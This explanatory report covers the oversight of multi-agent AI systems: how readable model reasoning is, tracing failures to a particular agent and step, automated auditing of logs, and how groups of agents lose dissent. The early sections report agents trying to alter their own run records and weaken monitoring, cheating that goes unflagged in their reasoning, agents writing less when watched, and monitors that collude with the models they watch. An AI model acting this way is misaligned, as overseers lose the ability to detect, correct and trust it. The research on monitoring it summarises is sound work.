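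The likely causes of reduced monitorability are hard for developers to avoid. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines two properties of models: how much they can do without written reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Better text prediction during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, raised the capacity for unwritten reasoning, as did some changes to model architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The paper calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the link with pretraining and asks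 all leading developers to publish such evidence for their own models. Better text prediction is a main goal of pretraining, so developers are unlikely to give it up to keep reasoning readable.

Training may recover some of the lost monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage needs no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one. Monitorability improved in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, which shows that the decline is not inevitable. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models with ordinary reasoning. It is not yet known whether the method would keep working in the most capable models, which can do more without writing out their reasoning.

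Written reasoning is still worth keeping for now. OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken monitoring, but 凤凰网科技 reports that their reasoning remained transparent in those cases and that METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. However, according to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If that likelihood falls as much again in later models, OpenAI expects to have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

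An investigator should therefore treat an admission in the reasoning as good evidence and its absence as very weak evidence. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models in another AISI study rarely flagged their cheating in their reasoning. In the licence case, the investigator should rely mainly on the amounts, limits and permissions in the log. Even if the buying agent's reasoning mentions only an urgent deadline, something else may have influenced it, such as a request for immediate payment in the supplier's invoice.

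### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Even with a complete and truthful log, someone has to work out which of many actions caused the failure. Researchers call this *failure attribution*. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For an agent i acting at step t, imagine replacing the action with a correct one and letting the rest of the run follow from it. The error is *decisive* if

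Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0

Several errors in one run may meet this condition, and the definition then picks the earliest.

Suppose the buying agent knew its limit was $5,000 and asked for $18,000 anyway, and the payment agent paid without looking up the limit. Correcting the request would have prevented the loss, and so would correcting the payment, if the right action was to refuse. Under the definition, the buying agent is at fault because it acted first.

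A firm that used the payment agent to enforce limits might reasonably disagree. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that accounts for assigned roles. If a later agent has the job of catching an earlier mistake, the rule places the failure at the step where that agent failed to catch it, because the run could still have recovered until then. Under this rule, the payment agent is at fault if its role included checking limits. Otherwise, the buying agent is at fault.

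The second rule suits a system of checks better because it holds checkers responsible for checking. But it works only if the institution has stated who must check what. If nobody was assigned the check, as with the unverified supplier in the payment office, a method that must assign the fault to an agent will still assign it to one, and the firm may replace or retrain that agent without fixing the gap in its rules.

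#### How well automated tracing works

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, labelling the agent and step responsible. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

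The researchers then gave the logs to language models in three ways. One model read the whole log at once, another went through it step by step until it saw a mistake, and a third repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

The logs were part of the difficulty because they recorded what agents produced but not what they received. If an agent searches for the wrong company, the investigator needs to know whether it misread its instructions or received the wrong name from another agent. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably traced from such a log.

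The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures from three systems. It includes each agent's inputs, instructions and tools, along with software for rerunning the systems. The table gives the accuracy of an AI investigator that looks up parts of the log as needed and is given the correct answer to the original task.

| What the AI investigator had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
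| The full log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The full log and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Recording inputs and settings helped far more than rerunning the system, which is a reason to include inputs in every audit trail entry. When the investigator had the full log but did not know the correct answer, accuracy fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent at fault and 26.1% for identifying the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an investigator can name the right agent but the wrong one of its actions, so agent accuracy is the easier test.

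Specialised tools have improved on general-purpose models. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced more than 2,000 labelled failures without asking people to read them. In failed runs, an AI model that knew the correct answer proposed a correction to each step in turn, and the researchers replayed the run until one correction made it succeed. In successful runs, they introduced an error into one step and kept the run if it then failed, so they already knew the cause. A small model trained on these examples beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Failures created this way may be easier to diagnose than natural ones, in which several small mistakes often accumulate.

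*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) uses a lightweight program that scores each step without generating text. In Who&When, it found the step responsible for a failure more often than methods based on large language models, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. This is promising for systems that produce too many logs to analyze cheaply with a large model.

More recent work focuses on cases that the original definition handles poorly. *DCFA* (2026) finds that existing methods often give shallow explanations and get worse on long logs, where a firm would most want help. *ASCon* (2026) allows several agents to be at fault and calls for identifying the kind of mistake each one made. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a single run may contain several steps whose correction would have prevented its failure.

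Human experts don't fully agree either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts who labelled TraceElephant reached 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, before they discussed their differences. Some of the machines' errors therefore involve questions with no clear answer. Still, a tool that names the wrong step about seven times in ten is mainly useful as a starting point for a human investigator. A firm that suspended agents based only on the tool's output would suspend the wrong one about a third of the time.

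The failures in these benchmarks were also unintentional. No agent was trying to shift the blame, and the investigator already knew that something had gone wrong. Deliberate fraud that nobody has reported is likely to be harder to trace.

### Who reads the log

At the experts' pace of 27 minutes per failure, one person would have needed about 15 working weeks to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined after the July incident. They had six days at OpenAI and used an AI model to read the transcripts. Most operators of large multi-agent systems will have to do the same. OpenAI now has AI systems monitor all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

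AI models can learn a good deal from a log. In tests by Dai and colleagues, three models read records of coding agents and correctly named the software fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. When given only the finished code, they did so in at most 17%. Naming the fault is simpler than identifying which of several agents caused a failure, which helps explain why the scores are so much higher than on TraceElephant.

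The same models assessed their own evidence poorly. Dai and colleagues asked them to quote the passages behind their answers and to label each one as corroborated if it rested on more than the agent's own account. The share of evidence the models labelled as corroborated exceeded the share that met the researchers' rule by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. Between 4% and 15% of the passages they quoted did not appear in the material. A manager who receives a confident report with quotations from the log could easily overestimate the strength of its case.

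A simple program can catch some of these errors by confirming that every quoted passage exists and showing who wrote it. Giving the AI reader more evidence may help less. When Dai and colleagues added the independent ledger described earlier, the models identified the fault about as often as before.

AI readers also miss things. According to The Decoder, AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have overlooked some cases. Readers built on the same model as the agents may share the agents' blind spots or, as happened after the July incident, their point of view. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for such monitoring to work. The last is that the monitor catches the harm, which it can fail to do because it is weak or because it colludes with the model it watches.

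False alarms become the main problem when violations are rare. If a log of a million actions contains 100 violations, an AI reader that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest actions would flag 90 violations and 9,999 honest actions. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be genuine, even though the reader would score a respectable 0.89 on OpenAI's measure. People who review such alerts soon stop taking them seriously.

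A firm can reduce this burden by sorting actions before anyone reads about them. A program can compare every payment with its limit, which takes little computing and no judgement. An AI reader can examine the cases that need judgement, and people can investigate the most serious alerts. People should also check a random sample of the payments the AI reader passed, because the alerts don't show what it missed. If they examine 200 of these payments and find two violations, the reader is missing roughly one violation per hundred payments it passes.

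### Whether an expected audit changes conduct

Reading a log can reveal violations, and the prospect of someone reading it may prevent them. The economist Benjamin Olken tested this deterrent effect among people in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a study of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects. Olken arranged for officials in randomly chosen villages to be told before construction began that an audit was certain.

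To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. Olken compared these estimates with what the villages reported spending. Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average.

The audits had credible consequences because auditors presented their findings at public village meetings, and officials who stole risked prosecution as well as embarrassment. Even where an audit was certain, some theft continued, and officials gave more project jobs to relatives. Some officials apparently switched to a form of misconduct that auditors were less likely to punish.

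Nobody appears to have shown the same effect for AI agents. A matching experiment would give identical agents different chances of an audit, attach a stated consequence to a bad result, and measure violations from a record the agents could not alter. The evidence so far comes from experiments designed for other purposes, and it is mixed. In the peer-preservation study, some models appeared to grade more honestly when they expected people to be watching, but in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, mentioning a human auditor made no clear difference to reporting.

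Agents may also respond by changing the evidence, as the July agents did when they tried to disguise their cheating. OpenAI has found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know a monitor is watching, 凤凰网科技 reports. The Indonesian officials similarly adapted by hiring relatives, but when agents write less, auditors also have less reasoning to examine.

Experiments on this question are also hard to interpret because models often suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release assessment, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. An agent told that nobody is watching may still behave as if someone is, which could explain a small difference between the watched and unwatched groups.

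Deterrence also requires a penalty that affects the agent's behaviour. An Indonesian official could lose money, reputation or liberty. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks loses nothing if the firm switches it off next week, so that prospect won't deter it unless its training or instructions make it act differently when it expects to be switched off. The people who build and run agents do respond to penalties, so announcing audits to vendors may prevent more violations than announcing them to agents. A firm could tell its payment agent's vendor that it will check every transfer above $10,000 and charge the vendor for violations. It could also sample smaller transfers without mentioning this in the agent's instructions, then compare the two groups over time to see whether violations were moving below the threshold.

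## How groups of agents lose disagreement

An audit trail can preserve an objection only if an agent raised it. When agents discuss a decision, those that disagree may go along with the majority, and facts that only one agent knows may never come up. The log then shows a unanimous decision, which gives a manager little reason to look further. *Artificial consensus* is agreement that comes from how agents interact rather than from the evidence or values they were given.

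### Facts that only one member holds

Psychologists have studied this problem in people since the 1980s with tasks called hidden profiles. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example in which three judges choose between two job candidates, A and B. All three know A's weaknesses and B's strengths. Each judge also knows two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses that the others don't know.

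| Candidate | What each judge knows | What the group knows |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| B | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

Every judge prefers B, so a vote would choose B unanimously. The judges can discover that A is better only by sharing what each of them knows.

Human groups are bad at pooling what their members know. A meta-analysis of 65 studies, summarized in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was divided among their members than when every member had all of it. In the experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups chose the worse option even though their members wanted the same things and had a financial incentive to choose well.

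*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, in which each group member starts with only some of the facts. It also gave three of the tasks to groups of four people. Groups of agents averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

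| Accuracy on the three tasks | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Facts split, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Facts split, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped both people and agents, but neither came close to the accuracy they reached when given all the facts. Among agents, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The larger groups had different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

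Sharing all the facts helps agents much more than it helps people. When Li and colleagues made every agent list all its facts in the first round, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003), participants received part of the information about some job candidates and then read a discussion that revealed all of it. They still hardly ever identified the best candidate, because people tend to judge new information in light of the preference they already have.

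The agents' main difficulty on HiddenBench was therefore sharing the facts, while people also struggle to use facts that contradict their first impression. The difference between agents and people may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. Many facts in HiddenBench rule out an option completely, such as a fire blocking an evacuation route, and are easier to use than a list of strengths and weaknesses. Most of the tasks also came from a process that kept only those GPT-4.1 could usually solve when given all the facts.

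### When agents keep an objection to themselves

An agent may also have the right answer and not say so. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested groups of 20 agents whose assigned private beliefs conflicted with a stated group norm. Depending on the model, between 64% and 94% of the agents that privately disagreed with the norm supported it in public.

*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when withheld dissent prevents a group from correcting itself. In each round, every agent sees the others' answers from the previous round. If the majority disagrees with an agent's private answer, the agent states the majority's answer with probability c. When it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a.

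Agents that state their own answer may reconsider it, and they do so more often when more of the others disagree. Let ρ be the chance that an agent reconsiders when everyone it sees disagrees, and r the chance that it then settles on the right answer. The net rate of correction is

γ = ρ(2r − 1)

If ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.7, γ is 0.2. If reconsidering is no better than tossing a coin, r is 0.5 and γ is 0.

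Now suppose that nearly all the agents start with the wrong answer. The few that are right always face a majority against them. From one round to the next, their number is multiplied by

1 + (1 − c)γ − ca

The term (1 − c)γ is the growth that comes from stating dissent, and ca is the loss from agents that state the majority's answer and then adopt it. The correct minority grows only if the gain exceeds the loss, which means that

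c < γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.2 and a = 0.3, the threshold is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If a rises to 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If agents withhold their dissent 30% of the time, the correct minority grows by 5% a round when a is 0.3 but shrinks by 4% a round when a is 0.6. A team can therefore tolerate less silence when its agents readily adopt the answers they have stated. If they never do, silence alone cannot trap the team in a wrong answer.

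#### Measuring real teams

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models, in teams of four or five agents that talked for three rounds. In each round, every agent gave a public answer and, in a separate query, a private answer that no other agent would see. An agent had an opportunity to dissent whenever its previous private answer differed from the majority's. The researchers counted the dissent as withheld if the agent then gave the majority's answer in public, and counted the majority's answer as adopted if the agent also gave it in private. To estimate γ, they compared how often agents facing disagreement changed from wrong to right with how often they changed from right to wrong. They then used a Bayesian method to turn these counts into a range of plausible values for each rate and for the threshold.

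Discussion had less advantage over a vote on the agents' initial answers when agents withheld more relative to their team's threshold. This held on the researchers' own hidden-profile task, on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses. The relationship was unclear on questions that required agents to combine several documents, where reconsideration did more harm than good.

Models that reason before answering withheld dissent less often than other models, but they adopted the majority's answer so readily that their threshold was very low. They were above it on the researchers' own task, whatever instructions they were given. Turning reasoning off increased the benefit of discussion in all six models tested this way.

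Agents withheld dissent less often and gained more from discussion when they were prompted to "state your honest answer even when it contradicts everyone else" and told that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement. Telling them that the team valued agreement had the opposite effect.

The researchers then controlled the public answers of four of the models. When they replaced every public answer with the majority's, discussion lost nearly all its benefit, which shows that visible dissent matters. Replacing public answers with private ones helped only GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the four. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private, so the replacement changed little.

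Some of what the researchers counted as withheld dissent was probably persuasion. Their count includes agents that changed their minds after seeing new evidence, and in most of the rounds counted for reasoning models, both the visible evidence and the agent's private answer favoured the majority. But the visible evidence was selective, because reasoning models tended to share clues that supported their own answers. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, shared more of the clues that pointed to the right answer and gained more from discussion. The formula underestimates how often teams recover from a wrong majority because it leaves out clue sharing, and real teams often recovered when an agent shared a hidden clue.

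### What survives a discussion

Even facts that agents do mention can disappear later. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, traced individual facts and positions through discussions of moral dilemmas and news stories. Their method, DelibTrace, has four steps:

1. GPT-5 breaks the background of a yes-or-no question into short facts and marks the critical ones, whose omission could change the answer.
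2. Each agent receives some of the facts and a starting position. Between them, the agents hold all the facts.
3. The agents write opening statements, then revise them over three rounds after reading statements from other agents.
4. After each round, a language model records which facts and which position each statement contains.

The table shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned when agents discussed news stories and could all read one another's statements.

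| Model | Opening statements | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 99.9% | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 99.8% | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |

Agents kept more of the critical facts in the moral dilemmas, ranging from 46.5% with GPT-4.1 to 78.3% with Qwen 3.5. Repeated rewriting explains only part of the loss. GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts when they revised their statements about the news three times without reading other agents' statements, compared with 67.8% when they interacted.

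The agents' positions converged at the same time. Wan and colleagues measured the spread of positions by their entropy, which is highest when a group is evenly split and zero when it is unanimous. For four agents, a two-two split has an entropy of 1 bit and a three-one split about 0.81 bits. In GPT-4.1 groups, entropy fell steadily from round to round. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but made little difference to how many facts survived. Agents can therefore keep disagreeing after they have lost the facts needed to settle the matter.

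These losses can change decisions. GPT-5 judged that the facts left after three rounds gave a misleading picture of 58.4% of the news stories and 64.5% of the dilemmas. In another test, which used only dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly with the full background, groups of agents got 19.2% wrong.

The experiment made facts unusually easy to lose. After the opening statements, agents saw only the latest one-paragraph statements, including their own, so a fact missing from all of them could not be recovered. Agents that can reread their original documents should lose fewer facts. Still, the instructions told agents to keep the facts they knew and the details of the event, and most of the loss occurred only when they interacted.

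### Debate compared with voting

A group can avoid these problems by having each agent answer alone and then choosing the most common answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this kind of voting with several forms of debate, using five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
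| Best of nine forms of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The researchers also proved that, under certain assumptions, debate doesn't make an agent more likely to be right on average. They represent an agent's belief as weights on the possible answers. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it has a 60% chance of answering correctly. It then sees its own answer and those of four agents with the same belief, and adds 1 to the matching weight for each. On average, three of the five answers are right, which brings the weights to 9 and 6, still 60%. If four are right, the chance rises to 67%, and if only two are right, it falls to 53%. These changes cancel out on average, a property that makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

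If five agents are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time without any debate, because their mistakes partly cancel out. Debate does not change each agent's average accuracy, so any improvement comes from combining their answers.

The proof assumes that an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it hears from, which is natural for copies of one model with the same information. It also assumes that agents count one another's answers without weighing the arguments, so it doesn't describe an agent that can recognise a good argument. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers, debate beat voting by several percentage points. Nobody has the answer key in practice, but the test shows how much it would help if agents favoured correct answers.

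Other studies find gains from debate. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, reports that groups of agents often outperform single agents, and that in some studies most of the gain came from using different families of models. Comparing a group with a single agent cannot separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of having several answers, so a vote might have produced some of these gains. But Choi and colleagues also found that debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions when they gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

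The formula from Mansuri and colleagues helps reconcile these results. If agents never withhold dissent and reconsidering is no better than chance, c and γ are both 0, and the correct minority stays the same size on average, much as in the martingale proof. If agents withhold some dissent and come to believe what they say instead, the minority shrinks and debate does harm. Debate helps when agents tend to recognise the right answer and enough of them speak up.

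Whether agents should discuss a question before voting also depends on whether they have the same information. Choi and colleagues gave every agent the same information, so the initial vote was usually good. In a hidden profile, the facts are deliberately divided among the agents so that their initial vote is wrong, and they can correct it only by sharing those facts. On HiddenBench, discussion raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 45 percentage points. A firm whose agents have all read the same documents should probably let them vote without discussion, but agents with different documents need to share what they know first.

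### Deference, shared training and summaries

Agents may agree because they defer to a majority, because they have learned to give the same answer, or because a summary has left out the reasons to disagree. These causes need different remedies.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, provides a way to separate deference from shared training. Shao used agents to re-create 100 human groups that had discussed which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with the answer that one participant had given before the discussion. Among the 45 groups in which every person spoke, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% for agents using a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode.

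Shao then hid the agents' messages from one another. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% of groups to 31%, so most of the agreement came from agents seeing what others had written. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%, which means most of these agents reached the same answer without contact. That answer was usually correct on the original puzzle, which the model may have seen in training. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 74% of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer.

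An agent can have good reasons to change its mind after seeing other agents' messages, so the effect in chat mode isn't all deference. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) isolated deference more cleanly in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*. They gave a model a list of facts, each labelled with the agents that held it. In hidden profiles where the widely held facts favoured a wrong option, removing or shuffling the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points. The labels weren't evidence for any option, since a fact was widely held only because the researchers had given it to every agent. People have a similar bias towards information that more members of their group hold.

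Shared training also affects questions of judgement. Wan and colleagues asked each model directly for its view on the questions its groups had discussed. The groups' final majority matched that view in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on who could read whose statements. The effect was moderate, since chance alone would produce a match about half the time on yes-or-no questions.

Mixing different models in a team did not clearly help preserve facts. A team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts about news stories. That is close to the 56% average for teams that used only one of these models, and less than the Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 teams kept.

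Summaries can remove disagreement even when the agents have discussed everything. In one of Imel and colleagues' tasks, a supplier had passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to respond to urgent repair calls. A summary that mentioned only the inspections would be accurate, but it could lead a firm to choose the wrong supplier.

The researchers tested summaries with scripted discussions in which agents stated every fact. They gave the summarizing model a length limit and told it to keep each distinct piece of evidence, along with any conditions, uncertainty and disagreements. A small Qwen model's accuracy fell from about 70% when it saw all the facts to 51% when it decided from these summaries. A small Llama model's accuracy fell much less, from about 62% to 59%.

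Minority opinions fare worse than facts held by a minority, because a summary can treat them as exceptions to the main view. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life, and asked participants whether they thought their own view was in the minority. Every model tested represented minority views less well than other views in its summaries.

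Agents may never say what a summary needs to include, so better summaries would not be enough. When Imel and colleagues let agents discuss HiddenBench tasks freely, a model that read the whole transcript chose the right option less often than one with no notes.

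## Protocols that record and use disagreement

A disagreement-preserving protocol records agents' differing judgments and their reasons, and passes both on with the decision. A full version has six parts: sealed first judgments, different models for different viewpoints, a shared list of evidence and caveats, a written minority opinion, a rule for what disagreement triggers, and a way to escalate to a human.

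Suppose a coding agent proposes a risky change to a firm's payment software. The change copies suppliers' bank details from an old database table with a security hole into a new encrypted one, then deletes the old table. Five agents review it in the afternoon, before it runs that night. Agent A considers security, B the correctness of the code, C the effect on suppliers, D recovery if something goes wrong, and E cost and timing. Four approve the change and D objects.

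### Sealed first judgments

Each agent reads the change alone and submits a verdict with its reasons. The software releases the five verdicts only when it has all of them, so no agent can change its verdict to match the majority. If the agents have different owners who don't trust the software's operator, each agent can first publish a cryptographic hash of its verdict combined with a secret random value, and reveal the text later.

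The agents then share what they know and judge again, since one of them may hold a fact that would change the others' verdicts. The log keeps both sets of verdicts, so a reader can see which agents switched and what they had read in between. This helps the reader tell whether the agents were persuaded by evidence or deferred to the majority.

In its sealed verdict, D rejects the change for two reasons. The copying script appears to skip suppliers with more than one bank account, and nobody has recently tested whether the firm could restore the old table from a backup.

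### Different models for different viewpoints

Sealing achieves little if all the agents would give the same answer. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) tested whether using different models makes judgments on policy questions more varied. Three agents each argued for one option, criticised the other two and replied to criticism. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate, and each ranked the options from an assigned viewpoint, such as security, risk tolerance or simplicity. They never saw one another's rankings.

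Sela ran 120 deliberations on two questions. For each question, 25 used one small model, Mistral-7B, in every role, and 35 used a different small model for each evaluator. If v evaluators rank the most popular option first, the concentration of first choices is

(v − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

where 7/3 is the number of votes each option would get in an even split. Concentration is 100% when all seven agree and 14.3% when they split 3–2–2.

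| Average concentration | One model | Different models | Different models, votes weighted by quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | 40.8% |
| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | 26.6% |

The options in the child-welfare case were intensive support for families, placing children outside the home, and standard practice with large caseloads. Intensive support won all 25 deliberations with one model and 32 of 35 with different models, while support for the leading option fell from about 5.6 of the seven evaluators to 4.5. Intensive support offers families more resources than the alternatives, so some of this agreement was probably reasonable.

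The housing case had no obvious favourite. With Mistral-7B alone, public housing won 23 of 25 deliberations. With different models, rent control won 15, public housing 12 and looser zoning rules 3, and 5 ended in a tie. A city relying only on Mistral-7B might have concluded that nearly everyone would support public housing, even people with very different values.

Low concentration doesn't prove that the evaluators represented their viewpoints well. Seven evaluators choosing at random would average about 29% concentration, higher than the housing result. These evaluators weren't choosing at random, since the one assigned to pragmatism put public housing first in 91% of runs, but the concentration measure can't show that.

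The comparison also changed several things at once. Sela replaced both the debaters' and the evaluators' models, and gave each viewpoint to the model that most used that viewpoint's typical vocabulary. The baseline used only one model, and another might have produced more varied answers. The results are good evidence that a single model can create artificial consensus, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from diversity itself.

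#### When quality control removes a viewpoint

Sela had Claude Sonnet 4 score how faithfully each evaluator reasoned from its assigned viewpoint, showing it the reasoning but not the votes. Sela weighted each evaluator's votes by its score. The weighting reduced concentration in the child-welfare case, because the low-scoring evaluators mostly agreed with the majority. It raised concentration slightly in the housing case, because the two highest-scoring viewpoints both favoured looser zoning. The weighting changed the winner in 19 of the 35 housing deliberations.

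A viewpoint can therefore lose influence because a weaker model happens to represent it. Sela recommends reporting the result with and without weighting. In the software review, the firm should not discount D's objection just because another agent writes more persuasively.

#### Three designs that failed

Before settling on this method, Sela tried three designs based on the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see feedback from the group and revise their answers.

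- Evaluators read summaries of everyone's criticisms. They tended to move to whichever option nobody had criticised, often one that none of them had originally supported.
- Evaluators read criticism only from the viewpoints most opposed to theirs. A single relevant argument was enough to make them switch, and a second round made the problem worse.
- Evaluators reread their own reasoning and checked whether it fitted their viewpoint. None changed its vote in ten test runs.

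Sela concludes that models of this size, 7 to 9 billion parameters, either keep their position or abandon it completely when given a counterargument. Leading models are far larger and may weigh arguments better. The failures still support keeping the sealed verdicts, because they preserve the agents' initial judgments even if the discussion goes wrong.

### A shared list of evidence and caveats

Agents built on different models can keep their different positions and still lose the facts behind them. If the software keeps a list of the evidence and its caveats outside the discussion, a fact stays on record even if every agent stops mentioning it. Changing which agents read one another's messages does not replace that list. When Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents pass statements about news stories along a chain, 27% of the critical facts remained after three rounds, compared with 32% when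 every agent read every statement.

Each entry in the list needs a source that other agents can open, the name of the agent that added it, and any condition that limits it. Sources are important because, as Wan and colleagues found, one malicious agent could insert misinformation as the group's shared facts dwindled. Agents should be able to challenge an entry but not delete it. They also shouldn't trim the list to the facts that seem critical, because people disagree about which facts those are. Three people who checked the facts that GPT-5 had marked as critical agreed with one another only moderately.

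After some discussion, the list for the software change has four entries:

| Entry | Added by | Source | Caveat or challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old table has a security hole | A | Security scan | No sign that anyone has exploited it |
| The change passes all its tests | B | Test log | The tests don't cover restoring a backup |
| The script skips suppliers with two bank accounts | D | Reading of the code | B disagrees |
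| The last successful restore was in March | D | Backup log | The table's format has changed since then |

The firm's software settles the third entry by running the script on a copy of the data. Every account appears in the new table, so D withdraws that part of its objection. The agents don't dispute the other entries, but they still disagree about what to do.

A shared list also makes disagreements about values easier to examine. *EJAI* (2026), a civic system for disputes over data centres, gives two AI personas the same evidence and has one respond to the other. A matrix then sets out their exchange for the public to judge. Because both personas start from the same evidence, readers can more easily see where their priorities differ.

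### The minority opinion

D should write its own objection, since another agent's summary may reduce it to "some concerns". The objection should state which entries in the list support it, what D would do instead, and what would change D's verdict. Here D would copy the data that night but keep the old table until the firm had successfully restored a backup, at which point D would approve the deletion.

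#### Assigned and sincere dissent

A firm could guarantee a minority opinion by appointing one agent as devil's advocate to argue against every proposal. Experiments with people suggest that this is a poor substitute for real dissent. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes one of them in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018). Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that the researchers had written but attributed to other members of the group. In some groups, one member argued for a higher sum, and participants learned either that the member believed this or that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but people who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view.

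In a later experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*) found that groups produced more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with a devil's advocate, whether or not participants knew the advocate's real opinion. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests this is because people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

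Assigned dissent can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared two formal methods of dissent in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which members debate two opposing plans. This doesn't contradict Nemeth's results, because dissent was assigned in both methods.

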